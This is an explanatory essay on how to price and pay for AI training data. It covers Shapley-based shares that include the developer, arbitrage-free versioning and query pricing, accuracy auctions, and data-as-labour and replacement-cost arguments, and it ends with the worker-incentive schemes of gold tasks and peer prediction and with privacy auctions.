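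The scheme must also be practical to compute. Four owners require 16 versions of the model, but 20 owners would require more than a million. A busy service would also have to score millions of outputs a day. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest scoring a random sample of outputs and applying the average shares to the day's income. In *Fast-DataShapley*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) instead train a second network to predict the Shapley values for any new output, so the main model needs no further retraining. They have tested this on image classifiers, and they also divide the payment for each prediction in proportion to the values.

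### The developer's share

All these calculations divide the value of a model among the people who supplied its data. The three writers receive the full 100 points under the efficiency condition, which leaves nothing for the developer, who paid for the computers and staff needed to turn the texts into a model.

Supporters can answer this objection within the theory by treating the developer as another contributor. Jia and colleagues assign zero utility to any group without the developer, since data alone produce no model, and to the developer alone. A group that includes both the developer and data contributors has the utility of its data. The Shapley value then gives a share to the developer and to each data contributor.

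The developer, A, B and C can now join in 24 different orders. The developer contributes the value of the texts that have already arrived. This is 0 if the developer comes first, an average of 53.3 if one writer is already there, an average of 86.7 if two are, and 100 if the developer comes last. These four positions are equally likely, so the developer receives 60. C gets 20, and A and B get 10 each. C loses half of its earlier amount, while A and B lose two thirds of theirs, because each now earns something only if it joins after the developer and before the other.

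Jia and colleagues prove that the developer always receives at least half when the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier. The same holds whenever datasets overlap, meaning that two groups of data are never worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Every joining order has a reverse, in which the contributors who came before the developer come after. The separate values of these two groups add up to at least the value of the full set, so the developer averages at least half of it. The share can be lower if the data complement one another. For example, if two datasets are worthless apart and worth 100 together, the developer and the two contributors each get a third.

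In experiments with this extended game, Wang, Deng and colleagues also found that the developer's share was much larger than any artist's or brand's. They consider this reasonable because no picture could exist without the developer.

The calculation addresses the objection that Shapley payments ignore the developer, but it rewards developers for being indispensable, regardless of what they spent. A developer who spent $1 million and one who spent $1 billion would receive the same share if their models performed equally well. The shares also depend on the number of developers. With one developer and one dataset, each side gets half. If a second developer could do the same work equally well, the owner of the dataset gets two thirds and each developer gets a sixth.

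Wang, Deng and colleagues expect that in practice the developer will decide what fraction of its revenue to share with contributors, and they offer the extended game as a principled way to choose that fraction. Unless the developer adopts it, the Shapley value determines only how the contributors divide their share.

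## Letting buyers' willingness to pay set the price

One way to set the total payment for data is to base it on what buyers are willing to pay. Data are useful only for what a buyer can do with them, and the buyer is best placed to judge what that is worth. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) point out in *A Marketplace for Data* that a 10% gain in prediction accuracy has a very different value for a hedge fund than for a logistics company trying to cut its inventory costs. Prices based on demand can reflect that difference, whereas a score in accuracy points would be the same for both. These prices also require no agreement about fairness, because a sale goes ahead whenever both sides gain from it.

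Suppose the hedge fund would pay $50 for a precise statistic, while the logistics company would pay $5 for a rough one. If the seller offers only the precise figure at $50, the logistics company goes without, even though another copy would cost the seller almost nothing. At $5, both buy, but the seller gives up $45 that the hedge fund would have paid. Sellers of information often respond by *versioning*, or offering better and worse products at different prices and letting customers choose.

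### Versions and arbitrage

A seller can make a less accurate version of a statistic by adding random noise. The noise's *variance* is the average squared error it causes. In an example from Cong and colleagues, an answer with variance 5 costs $5 and one with variance 1 costs $50. A buyer who wants the more accurate answer can instead buy the $5 answer five times and average the results. If the seller adds independent noise each time, the errors partly cancel, and averaging n answers divides the variance by n. The buyer therefore gets variance 1 for $25, half the listed price. Buying cheap products to assemble an expensive one is a form of *arbitrage*.

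If the price is proportional to 1/variance, buyers can't save money by averaging noisier answers. For example, if an answer with variance v costs $25/v, five answers with variance 5 cost $5 each, or $25 in total, the same as one answer with variance 1.

Other price lists are also safe. Let x = 1/v be the *precision* of an answer and p(x) its price. A buyer who combines two independent answers in the best way gets a precision equal to the sum of theirs. An *arbitrage-free* price list therefore has to meet two conditions:

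- **Monotone.** A more precise answer never costs less: if x ≤ y, then p(x) ≤ p(y).
- **Subadditive.** An answer never costs more than two others whose precisions add up to the same total: p(x + y) ≤ p(x) + p(y).

If an answer with variance 5 sells for $5, the seller can charge anything from $5 to $25 for an answer with variance 1. The seller can charge less per unit of precision for the more precise answer, but not more.

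This limits how closely prices can follow willingness to pay. The hedge fund would pay $50, but if the $5 version is on sale, the seller can collect only $25 from it, for a total of $30 from both customers. The seller earns more by withdrawing the cheap version, which leaves the logistics company with nothing. Alternatively, the seller could make the cheap version less precise. At variance 10, a buyer would need ten $5 answers to match the precise one, so the seller can again charge the hedge fund $50. Both customers can then buy, provided the logistics company will still pay $5 for the noisier figure.

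*A Theory of Pricing Private Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2012) shows how widely prices can vary. In one example, the exact total of 1,000 voters' ratings of a candidate costs $10,000, while a total with variance 5,000 costs $1. A total with variance 50 can then cost at most $100, because a buyer could average 100 of the $1 answers to get the same variance. The exact total can cost far more because no number of noisy answers is sure to reproduce it.

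According to *A Survey on Data Pricing* (2020), buyers may still find arbitrage under this framework when they purchase bundles of answers or accept slightly biased estimates, and the framework does not show which safe price list earns the most. A price quote can also reveal information. If the price depends on how many records match a request, for example, a buyer can learn that number by asking for a quote.

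### Pricing questions put to a database

Arbitrage is also possible without noise when a seller offers parts of a database. *Query-Based Data Pricing* (Koutris, Upadhyaya and colleagues, 2012) describes a firm that sold a list of American businesses for $399, the companies with an email address for $299, and the businesses in Washington State for $199. A customer who needed a few counties in several states had to buy the full list. The firm could add a price for each county, but the prices might then conflict. If some counties in a state have no businesses, for instance, a buyer could get the whole state's data by paying only for the others.

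Under *query-based pricing*, the seller sets a few prices and a program calculates the rest. A query is a question put to the database, and the calculated prices must meet two conditions:

- **Arbitrage-free.** If a buyer can work out the answer to one query from the answers to others, it costs no more than those others combined. The national list, for example, cannot cost more than the 50 state lists together.
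- **Discount-free.** The program adds no discounts beyond those the seller has chosen.

Koutris and colleagues prove that, if the seller's own prices are consistent, only one method of pricing all other queries meets both conditions. Under this method, each query costs as much as the cheapest combination of listed products that contains its answer. A request for Washington businesses with email addresses would cost $199, assuming the Washington list includes the addresses. A request for all the businesses in three Oregon counties would still cost $399, because only the full list is sure to contain them. To win that customer, the seller would have to add prices for some counties.

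A smaller answer can cost more than a larger one. A list of the Fortune 500 companies may be cheap, while a list of the few whose shares an analyst recommends is expensive, because the buyer cannot work out the recommendations from the full list.

Finding the cheapest combination is quick for some common types of query but NP-hard for others, so no known method is fast in every case. In *Toward Practical Query Pricing with QueryMarket*, Koutris, Upadhyaya and colleagues built a system that treats the hard cases as a standard optimisation problem. The system also uses each buyer's purchase history to avoid charging twice for the same information.

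These rules make a price list consistent, but the prices can still be too high or too low. Koutris and colleagues note that giving everything away is also arbitrage-free. The seller still has to find out what customers will pay.

### Selling noisy versions of a model

*Model-based Pricing for Machine Learning in a Data Marketplace* (Chen, Koutris and Kumar, 2018) applies versioning to trained models. A broker trains the best model it can on the seller's data, adds random noise to the model's parameters and sells the result. Because the broker trains only once, it can produce a new version almost immediately. The customer sees a curve of expected error against price and chooses a point on it, or names a budget or a maximum error.

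A customer could buy several noisy copies of a model and average their parameters to get a better one, just as with noisy statistics. Chen and colleagues prove that this is never cheaper than buying the better model directly exactly when prices are monotone and subadditive in the precision of the parameters.

One of their examples has four versions, with precisions 1 to 4, and a quarter of the customers want each. The table adds the price lists and revenues that follow from their rules, with amounts in dollars:

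| Precision | Customers' valuation | Best arbitrage-free price | Price under the faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | 280 | 250 | 225 |
| 4 | 350 | 300 | 300 |
| **Average revenue per customer** | **220** | **200** | **193.75** |

The seller cannot collect an average of $220 by charging everyone their full valuation, because customers who want precision 3 would combine the first two versions for $250, and those who want precision 4 would buy the second version twice for $300. The average would fall to $200, the same as under the best arbitrage-free price list.

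Finding the best list is computationally hard in general. Chen and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition, that the price per unit of precision never rises. This makes the calculation fast and guarantees at least half of the maximum revenue. In their experiments, the method earned up to 81.2 times as much as simpler schemes. That figure is weak evidence about real markets, because the researchers chose the demand curves and one of the simpler schemes charged everyone the highest valuation. In the example above, the faster method earns 38% more than the best single price, $280, which earns an average of $140 per customer.

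The proofs cover simple models such as linear and logistic regression, and Chen and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. Versioning is also socially wasteful, because the broker deliberately damages a model that it could supply intact for the same cost. But without versioning, customers with little money might get no model.

### An auction for accuracy

These methods assume that the seller already knows what customers will pay. Agarwal and colleagues design a marketplace that learns this from bids. In their example, shops sell minute-by-minute counts of their visitors, and logistics companies want to forecast demand. A logistics company cannot tell which shops' data would help, but it knows how much forecasting errors cost it. It therefore bids for accuracy, offering, say, $1,000 for each percentage point of improvement.

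The marketplace deals with one customer at a time:

1. It sets a price per unit of accuracy before it sees the bid.
2. If the bid is at least as high as the price, it uses the data as they are. If the bid is lower, it adds noise in proportion to the shortfall.
3. It trains a model and gives the customer the predictions but not the data.
4. It charges for the improvement in accuracy, divides the money among the shops and updates the price for the next customer.

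Customers might bid less than accuracy is worth to them in the hope of paying less. To prevent this, the marketplace uses a payment rule from the economist Roger Myerson. If b is the bid and G(b) is the resulting gain in accuracy, the payment is:

b × G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz

The rule charges for each bit of accuracy at the lowest bid that would have secured it. Suppose the price is $1,000 a point, the undamaged data add 10 points, and lower bids get proportionally less. For a company that values each point at $800, the possible results include:

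| Bid | Points gained | Value to the company | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 6 | $4,800 | $1,800 | $3,000 |
| $800 (honest) | 8 | $6,400 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| $1,000 | 10 | $8,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

An honest bid is always best, provided that a higher bid never leads to worse predictions.

The marketplace also has to learn what price to set. It starts with a list of equally weighted candidate prices, and for each customer it picks one at random, favouring those with higher weights. It then calculates what every candidate would have earned from that customer and raises the weights of the successful ones. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the average revenue approaches that of the best fixed price, whichever customers arrive. Their upper bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of customers, so it is about seven times smaller after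 10,000 customers than after 100.

Even the best fixed price may earn much less than the data could. The marketplace sets one price for all datasets because learning a separate price for each would take too much computation. But if some customers need only dataset 1 and would pay a lot, while others need only dataset 2 and would pay little, two prices would earn more.

The marketplace must still measure each shop's contribution, because customers pay for the combined effect of many shops' data. It divides the money using an estimate of the Shapley value. The design also does not account for rivalry between customers, although a hedge fund might pay extra to be the only one with a dataset. The auction is harder to run for large language models, because the payment depends on how accurate the model would have been at every lower bid. The marketplace can check this quickly for a small forecasting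 model, but not for one that takes months to train.

Hossain and Chen (2023), in *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality*, observe that real data markets have not adopted such mechanisms and that sellers usually post fixed prices.

### Fairshare pricing

*Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which sellers, such as annotators, set their own prices with the help of data valuation. Sellers arrive one at a time, each with a dataset. Everyone can see an estimate of how much each dataset would improve each developer's model. Each developer buys the combination of datasets within its budget that brings it the most value after subtracting the price. The most a developer will pay for a new dataset depends on the extra value the dataset would bring and on how much money the developer has left.

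Zhang and colleagues prove that a seller earns the most by setting the price at the most that one of the developers would pay. If one developer would pay up to $100 and another up to $60, the seller charges both $60 and earns $120. If the second would pay only $40, selling to both would earn just $80, so the seller charges $100 and sells only to the first.

They argue that developers should accept these prices even when they could bargain for less, because underpaid sellers leave. In their simulations, a seller who receives half the optimal price has a 50% chance of returning in the next period. Suppose a dataset is worth 2 to a developer, who can spend 1 per period and values each period 5% less than the one before. If the developer always pays the optimal price of 1, its net gains total 20. If it pays 0.5, it nets 1.5 in the first period but expects less than 3 in total, because the seller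 is likely to leave soon.

The main simulation had two developers, ten sellers and 100 periods. It compared the optimal price with a reduced price, a random price and a "current" price, which Zhang and colleagues set at 10% of a dataset's average value to the model. Low prices benefited developers at first, but sellers then left and trade collapsed. Under optimal prices, the developer with the larger budget gained the most in total, while the one with the smaller budget did worse in the short term but kept its supply of data.

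These results depend heavily on how the simulated sellers behave. At a tenth of the optimal price, nine out of ten sellers leave after each period and no newcomers replace them, whereas a real platform that pays badly may be able to keep recruiting. The 10% figure for current pay is also an assumption rather than a measurement.

The word "fair" is questionable too. With one seller and one developer, the optimal price is the developer's whole gain or its whole budget, whichever is smaller. The developer in the example profits only because its budget is smaller than its gain, and one with a large enough budget would pay everything it gained from the data.

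### Judging data before buying

Fairshare pricing assumes that everyone knows what a dataset is worth before the sale. The inspection problem makes this unlikely, and the same problem affects any other price based on willingness to pay. Agarwal and colleagues avoid it by having the marketplace test the data and charge only for the improvement. Developers who want the data itself need another solution, which could be a small trial before they buy.

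Training experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that good estimates of each example's value would help buyers. They used three models with between 410 million and about 1 billion parameters, and bought up to 4,000 examples of mathematical, medical or physical reasoning problems. They chose examples by comparing each one's gradient with those of 200 examples of the target task. Overall, this produced better models than buying at random or treating all examples as equally valuable. It also cost less than buying at random, although treating all examples as equally valuable was cheapest. But the method needs the gradient of every example on offer, so someone must have access to all the data before the sale.

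*Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (Zeng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) values datasets using only a small preview of each. Suppose a developer wants to adapt a language model to a task but has few examples of that task. The developer computes the average gradient for each preview and for its own examples, which are the target. It can then compare each preview's gradient with the target gradient by taking their dot product, as In-Run Data Shapley does.

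Scoring each dataset separately can lead the developer to buy duplicates. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1), two identical datasets have gradient (1, 0.1), and a third has gradient (0, 1). Their dot products with the target are 1.1, 1.1 and 1, so a developer who could afford two datasets would buy the identical pair. Zeng and colleagues instead look for the weighted combination that comes closest to the target. In this example, a weight of 1 on one of the duplicates and 0.9 on the third dataset matches the target exactly.

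In their experiments across several tasks, this method led to better models than earlier valuation methods and required little extra computation. The possible error in the scores shrinks with the square root of the preview's size, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. The error can also be larger when more datasets are on offer. These guarantees hold only if the previews represent the full datasets, so a seller who showed only the best examples could mislead the buyer.

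Like other valuation scores, these can help a developer decide which dataset to buy first, but they do not settle its price.

### Competition between sellers and between buyers

Competition helps to settle prices in an ordinary market, but *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may fail to do so for data. Suppose ten small customers have $1 each and one large customer has $10, and all can buy part of a dataset. The large customer wants only dataset A. The small customers find A ten times as useful as dataset B, and they choose A when both offer equal value for money.

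If A costs $10 and B costs $1, everyone spends their money on A. B's seller cuts its price to 99 cents and wins the small customers. A's seller wins them back by charging $9.90, and the cuts continue. Once A's price has fallen to about $5, its seller earns more by returning to $10 and relying mainly on the large customer. B's seller can then raise its price too, and the cycle starts again. Limited stock would stop a seller of an ordinary good from taking every customer, but a data seller can supply them all.

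In the most unstable market that Ray Chaudhury and colleagues found, whatever the current prices, at least one seller can raise its revenue by more than 36% by changing its price. If sellers can charge more per record as a customer buys more, there is a set of prices at which no seller could more than double its revenue by switching to a uniform price per record, but this is a weak guarantee. In simulations, news agencies selling data for predicting share prices reached fully stable prices every time, so endless price cycles may be rare in practice.

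Competition between buyers causes a different problem, because one firm's purchase can harm its rivals. Hossain and Chen study buyers who choose freely among datasets at fixed prices. In their worst case, each buyer picks the dataset that is slightly better for itself but harms the others, and all end up with no net benefit. If they had all chosen their next-best option, they would have kept almost the full benefit.

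Hossain and Chen propose that the platform charge each buyer for the harm its purchases do to competitors, and compensate it for the harm their purchases do to it. The payments cancel out across all buyers. If the platform charges the full amount and estimates the harm accurately, the buyers' choices produce the greatest total benefit. But the platform would need to know how much each purchase hurts every competitor, and even the buyers may not know what a dataset is worth until they use it.

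A seller can also consider rivalry between customers when deciding how much to reveal to each one. In *Data Market Design through Deep Learning*, Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes (2026) trained neural networks to design menus of products that each reveal part of the seller's information. The networks reproduced the known revenue-maximising designs almost exactly, including some for buyers who lose when their competitors are better informed.

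Competing firms may also exchange data without setting a price. Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, study when such an exchange would last. If customers all go to the firm with the most accurate predictions, there is always an exchange that no group of firms would want to leave. If less accurate firms keep some customers, there may be no such exchange, because a firm may give away a lot of data in return for a small improvement in its own accuracy.

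## Paying for the work and the loss of privacy behind the data

A price based on demand does not reflect the time people spend producing data or the privacy they lose. Someone who labels scans for an afternoon spends the same time whether or not the model makes money, and a patient whose record leaks loses privacy either way. Some people therefore hold that pay should compensate for the time and the loss of privacy, regardless of what the model later earns.

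Their case resembles the case for wages. A bakery pays its staff even for bread it fails to sell, because the owner chose what to bake and keeps the profit in good weeks. A developer likewise chooses the project, can spread its risks over many products, and keeps most of the gain from a success, while a labeller can do none of this. Work is also easier to measure than contribution, since a developer can count hours without retraining a model thousands of times. But any cost-based price ignores demand and competition, as Cong and colleagues point out. A dataset may cost more to produce than anyone will pay for it. Cost therefore works better as a minimum than as a full theory of price, because a developer who can't cover the cost of the work shouldn't order it.

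### Data as labour

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) extends the argument to people who do not think of themselves as working. Its co-authors include the economist Glen Weyl and the technologist Jaron Lanier, who had criticised the culture of free online services in a 2013 book. The paper argues against treating data as capital, a by-product of consumption that firms may collect and keep. If data are treated as labour, they belong to the users who generate them, and payment encourages those users to supply more and better data.

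Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues think people should be paid for data partly because it would be more efficient to pay those who know most about the task. Free services collect plenty of data about what people watch and buy, but much less about how they do their jobs, because workers expect pay and their employers guard internal records. Developers therefore either hire labellers who lack the context or coax free answers out of users, as the language app Duolingo and the reCAPTCHA security test do.

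They blame the lack of payment partly on habit, since early internet firms taught users to expect free services, and partly on *monopsony*, the power of a dominant buyer to hold down pay. Their evidence concerns how much more work people supply when pay rises. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, Dube and colleagues found that a 1% rise in pay brought in well under 1% more work. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues estimated an even weaker response among people who earned loyalty points for searching with Microsoft's Bing. In the textbook model, if a 1% rise in pay brings in 0.5% more work, a dominant buyer pays only a third of what the work is worth to it.

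The same figures weaken the argument about productivity. If users search about as much however much they are paid, higher pay would transfer money to them but bring in little extra data. But the productivity argument is about data from people such as nurses and translators, who would have to make a special effort to provide it, and the Bing result may not apply to them.

Treating data as labour also does not settle how much to pay. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues hope to base pay on estimates of each data point's marginal value, which raises the same measurement problems as Shapley payments. They expect fair pay to depend on bargaining power as well, through regulation, data unions and competition between technology firms.

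### The cost of writing the training data again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, put a figure on the work behind the text. They estimate replacement cost by asking what a developer would have to pay people to write a collection of text as large as its training set. They assume that a writer produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For a trillion words, the sum is:

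- 30 × 60 = 1,800 words an hour
- $3.85 / 1,800 ≈ $0.00214 a word
- $0.00214 × 1 trillion ≈ $2.1 billion

This is about 556 million hours of typing, or a year's full-time work for some 278,000 people.

Kandpal and Raffel applied the method to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They compared the results with estimates of each model's training cost, including hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. For every model, the data would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. They give the overall range as 10 to 1,000 times, although their figure is 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They also compared dataset costs with the annual revenue of ten developers. The data would have cost eight of them more than 10% of their revenue, and three of them more than their entire revenue.

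Training budgets have been rising fast. Leading models of that period, such as GPT-4, had cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and Kandpal and Raffel expected billion-dollar training runs soon. With a training budget of $1 billion, one trillion words would cost about twice as much as the training, and ten trillion words about 21 times as much. Kandpal and Raffel report that training costs were doubling every nine months and datasets every eight. If both trends continued for two years after 2024, training costs rose about sixfold and datasets grew eightfold, so the ratio of data cost to training cost would be slightly higher in late 2026, assuming that people, not other models, wrote the extra text. The ratio is a poor guide to what developers owe, because halving the cost of training would double it even if the amount of text stayed the same.

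Kandpal and Raffel call their estimate deliberately low. It assumes a writing speed of 30 words a minute, which allows time for typing but not for thought, research or editing. At that speed they would have written their own paper in about two hours, and they say it took considerably longer. Their method values a 300,000-word textbook at $642 and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560. The publisher spent $32 million on the encyclopaedia's 15th edition before printing, nearly 400 times as much. The wage they assume is also low, since reported pay for data annotation ranges from about $1 to $50 an hour, and expert contractors can earn more.

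These reasons suggest that the estimate's price per word is too low, but its number of words may be too high. Kandpal and Raffel assume that an equally useful dataset must be equally large, yet they cite research in which training on the same text four times worked nearly as well as training on new text. A developer that had to pay for every word might therefore order only a quarter as many. It could also start with the hundreds of billions of words that are in the public domain or that authors have licensed for free reuse. Even so, a quarter of the words at *Britannica*'s cost per word would come to nearly a hundred times the original estimate, so this objection doesn't refute the claim that good training text would be very expensive to replace.

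It is harder to show that developers owe this sum to the authors. People wrote most of the text for other reasons. A manufacturer publishes a manual to help sell washing machines, and someone answers a question on a forum because they enjoy it. Training on these texts takes none of their authors' time, so replacement cost measures what the developer saved, not what the authors lost. Defenders can reply that users who share a cost should each pay part of it, as newspaper readers and advertisers do, even though each could argue that the paper would exist without them. But this doesn't determine how much the developer should pay. The cost argument is therefore strongest for work that a developer orders, and for writers who would stop if the combined income from all uses of their work didn't support them.

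Cost is also a poor guide to usefulness. A per-word rate would pay as much for a page of spam as for an equally long explanation of tax law, and it would reward the 16% of texts that scored below zero in the GPT-2 study. Paying regardless of usefulness is normal for commissioned work, because an employer who orders something useless still owes the wages, but it is hard to justify for text that nobody ordered.

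Since few companies could afford to pay in advance, Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties, which would give contributors a percentage of a model's revenue. But contributors would then earn nothing if the model made no money, and basing pay on the cost of producing the data was meant to protect them from that risk.

### Checking labels with known answers

To stop workers from answering at random for a fixed fee, many developers mix in *gold tasks*, questions they already know the answers to, and base pay on the answers to those. Workers can't tell which questions are gold tasks.

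In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) also let workers reply "I'm not sure". Their example has three gold tasks and a reward that starts at 10 cents. Each correct answer doubles the reward, so three correct answers earn 80 cents. "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

The doubling encourages workers to answer only when they are more than 50% sure. Suppose a worker has 20 cents so far and is 70% sure of the next answer. Answering gives a 70% chance of 40 cents, which is worth 28 cents on average. Skipping leaves the worker with 20 cents. At 40% confidence, answering is worth only 16 cents on average. A developer who wants workers to be at least 80% sure can multiply the reward by 1/0.8 = 1.25 instead of 2.

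Another honest rule would add up the rewards: 26.7 cents for a correct answer, 13.3 for a skip and nothing for an error. It is kinder to careful workers but pays far more to people who make no effort. The table gives earnings in cents when each question has two possible answers:

| Behaviour on the three gold tasks | Doubling rule | Adding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 80 | 80 |
| Two correct, one wrong | 0 | 53.3 |
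| Skips all three | 10 | 40 |
| Guesses all three (average) | 10 | 40 |

Shah and Zhou prove that paying nothing after one mistake follows from a much milder condition: a worker whose attempted gold answers are *all* wrong receives the minimum, which is zero here. At 50% confidence, a worker must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so the pay for a skip has to be the average of the pay for a right answer and the pay for a wrong one. Under the condition, a worker who gets one question wrong and skips the rest earns zero. If the worker answers one of the skipped questions instead, the pay for right and wrong must still average zero, and since pay can't be negative, both must be zero. Repeating this step shows that one error always cancels the reward.

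Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, such as recognising images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form that paid a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 used the doubling rule, and 35 used a version with several levels of confidence. Workers under the new rules made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and total pay was about the same or lower. When the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote, the doubling rule usually still gave fewer errors, often half as many or fewer. The ordinary form had no "I'm not sure" option, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of letting people skip questions.

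The rule also conflicts with the principle that pay should cover the work. A careful worker who is right 90% of the time has a 27% chance of making at least one mistake in three checks and losing the whole reward. Shah and Zhou reply that people do tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so their earnings average out. Their formula also allows a guaranteed minimum, which a developer who accepts the principle would have to set high enough to pay for the worker's time.

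Gold tasks need known answers, but much of the labelling for language models consists of choosing the better of two replies, where reasonable people disagree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend checks that look like ordinary questions but have answers almost everyone would agree on. They combine a base salary with a bonus for passing the checks. In experiments on the survey platform Prolific, these checks revealed careless work better than the usual attention tests, which instruct people to pick a particular answer. In theory, though, adding checks helps only slowly because annotators adjust their effort to the test. With n checks, the remaining problem shrinks roughly as 1/√(n log n).

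### Paying for agreement

A developer with no known answers can compare workers with one another. The simplest scheme pays two workers whenever they agree, but they can earn the maximum by always giving the same answer. *Peer prediction* instead pays for agreement above the level that chance would produce. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version by Dasgupta and Ghosh that uses several tasks. A worker earns a reward for agreeing with a colleague about the same item, and pays a penalty if the two workers' answers about different items match.

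Suppose two workers judge whether images are violent. After looking carefully, both say yes to 40% of the images, both say no to 30%, and they disagree about the other 30%, with each worker saying yes to half of those. Their answers about the same image match 70% of the time. Each says yes 55% of the time, so their answers about different images match 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. If the reward and the penalty are both $1, honest work earns an average of 70 − 50.5 = 19.5 cents per scored image.

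A worker who tosses a coin matches a careful colleague half the time, whether their answers are about the same image or different ones. The reward and the penalty therefore cancel out, and the worker earns nothing on average. A worker who always says yes matches the colleague 55% of the time in both comparisons and also earns nothing on average.

When there are more than two possible answers, requiring exact matches is too strict, because someone who calls a face "joyful" has partly confirmed a colleague's "happy". Shnayder and colleagues therefore count two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than chance would predict. They prove that no combination of strategies then earns workers more than answering honestly, and that workers who answer without looking at the item earn strictly less.

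Honest work is still not the only *equilibrium*, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour. If everyone else answers at random, a careful worker also earns zero and has wasted the effort. If all workers swapped the labels, saying yes for no and no for yes, they would earn exactly as much as honest ones.

A more serious problem is that workers can coordinate on something other than the question. Suppose they say yes whenever an image's file number is even. They always agree about the same image and agree about different images half the time, so they earn 50 cents instead of 19.5 without looking at the images. The proofs rule this out by assuming that workers have only their own judgement of each item to go on. Gao and colleagues suggest checking a random share of the answers against the truth, which again requires gold tasks.

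Language models have made such coordination easy. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study which found that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used a model to summarise text. Workers who copy the same model agree more often than honest workers do. To correct for this, the developer can ask a model the same questions, group the items by its reply, and compare workers' answers only within each group. If two workers copy that model, their answers match on every item in a group, so the reward and the penalty cancel again.

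In tests on two datasets of subjective judgements, with simulated cheats, the method was the most reliable of those compared. It works best when the developer uses the same model the cheats use, and it catches people who copy or guess on some of their tasks. It may miss someone who forms an honest opinion and then decides when to replace it with the model's.

Peer prediction can also score the models themselves. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model's answer scores higher if it helps another model predict what other participants will answer. These scores replace monetary payments and are used to evaluate and train models.

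### Buying privacy at auction

Personal records may take no work to produce, but sharing them can harm the people they describe. To pay for that harm, a buyer needs to measure it. *Differential privacy*, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. The publisher adds random noise, so the same data can produce different results. A calculation is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small.

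The limit also covers the consequences of the result. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an insurer would refuse a patient if a study did not use her record. If the study is differentially private with ε = 0.1, using her record can raise that chance to at most about 2.2%.

*Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) treats privacy loss, ε, as a quantity that people can sell. In the simplest version of its model, a person's cost is v × ε, where v reflects how much that person has at stake. Someone with v = $500 would want at least $5 for a loss of 0.01. A researcher might want to know how many of a hospital's patients have some embarrassing condition. Patients can't lie about the condition, since the hospital has their records, but they can exaggerate their costs.

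Ghosh and Roth prove that reaching a given accuracy requires buying a minimum amount of privacy from a minimum number of people. With 1,000 patients, for example, the researcher could buy ε = 0.01 of privacy from 900 of them, count half of the remaining 100 as having the condition, and add noise with an average size of 100. The estimate would be within 160 of the truth at least two thirds of the time. Drawing a small random sample would not avoid the need to buy privacy from many people, because everyone who might be in the sample bears some risk.

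The researcher then has to find the cheapest sellers without encouraging them to exaggerate. Suppose the researcher needs data from two of three patients. For the same loss of privacy, Ana's cost is $1, Ben's is $2 and Carol's is $4. The auction buys from the two lowest bidders and pays each of them the third-lowest bid, so Ana and Ben each receive $4. Ben gains nothing by claiming a cost of $3, because he still receives $4. If he claims $5, Carol replaces him and he loses a profit of $2. If Carol bids $1.50 to win, she receives Ben's bid of $2, which is less than her cost.

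This protects the buyer from sellers who exaggerate their costs, but the buyer pays $8 when the actual costs are only $3. Ghosh and Roth show that no other auction of this type can guarantee the same purchase for less while keeping bids honest and paying all the sellers alike. They also design a version for a researcher with a fixed budget, which buys from as many people as the budget allows. Each additional seller makes the estimate more accurate but also increases everyone's loss of privacy, so the price per person has to rise.

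### When the asking price reveals the secret

The auction pays people for the use of their medical facts but not for what their bids reveal. Ghosh and Roth give the example of Alice, who asks much more for her privacy after visiting an oncologist, so anyone who learns of the increase can guess the reason.

Ghosh and Roth prove that an auction cannot produce a useful count if bids need the same protection as medical facts and people's costs can be arbitrarily high. The result covers any scheme that asks people to state their costs and pays everyone at least that much. If such a scheme protects the bids, it cannot guarantee a smaller error than simply guessing that half the patients have the condition.

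The proof uses the researcher's total bill. For any useful count, the patients' losses of privacy must add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29, however much they value privacy. If every patient values a unit of privacy at $1 million or more, the bill must be at least about $288,000, so any smaller bill has zero probability. The researcher sees the bill, so it must not reveal much about the bids. Differential privacy therefore limits the factor by which a change in bids can multiply the probability of any bill. Since zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, a bill below about $288,000 is impossible even when every patient would accept a few cents. Repeating the argument with ever higher values rules out every finite bill.

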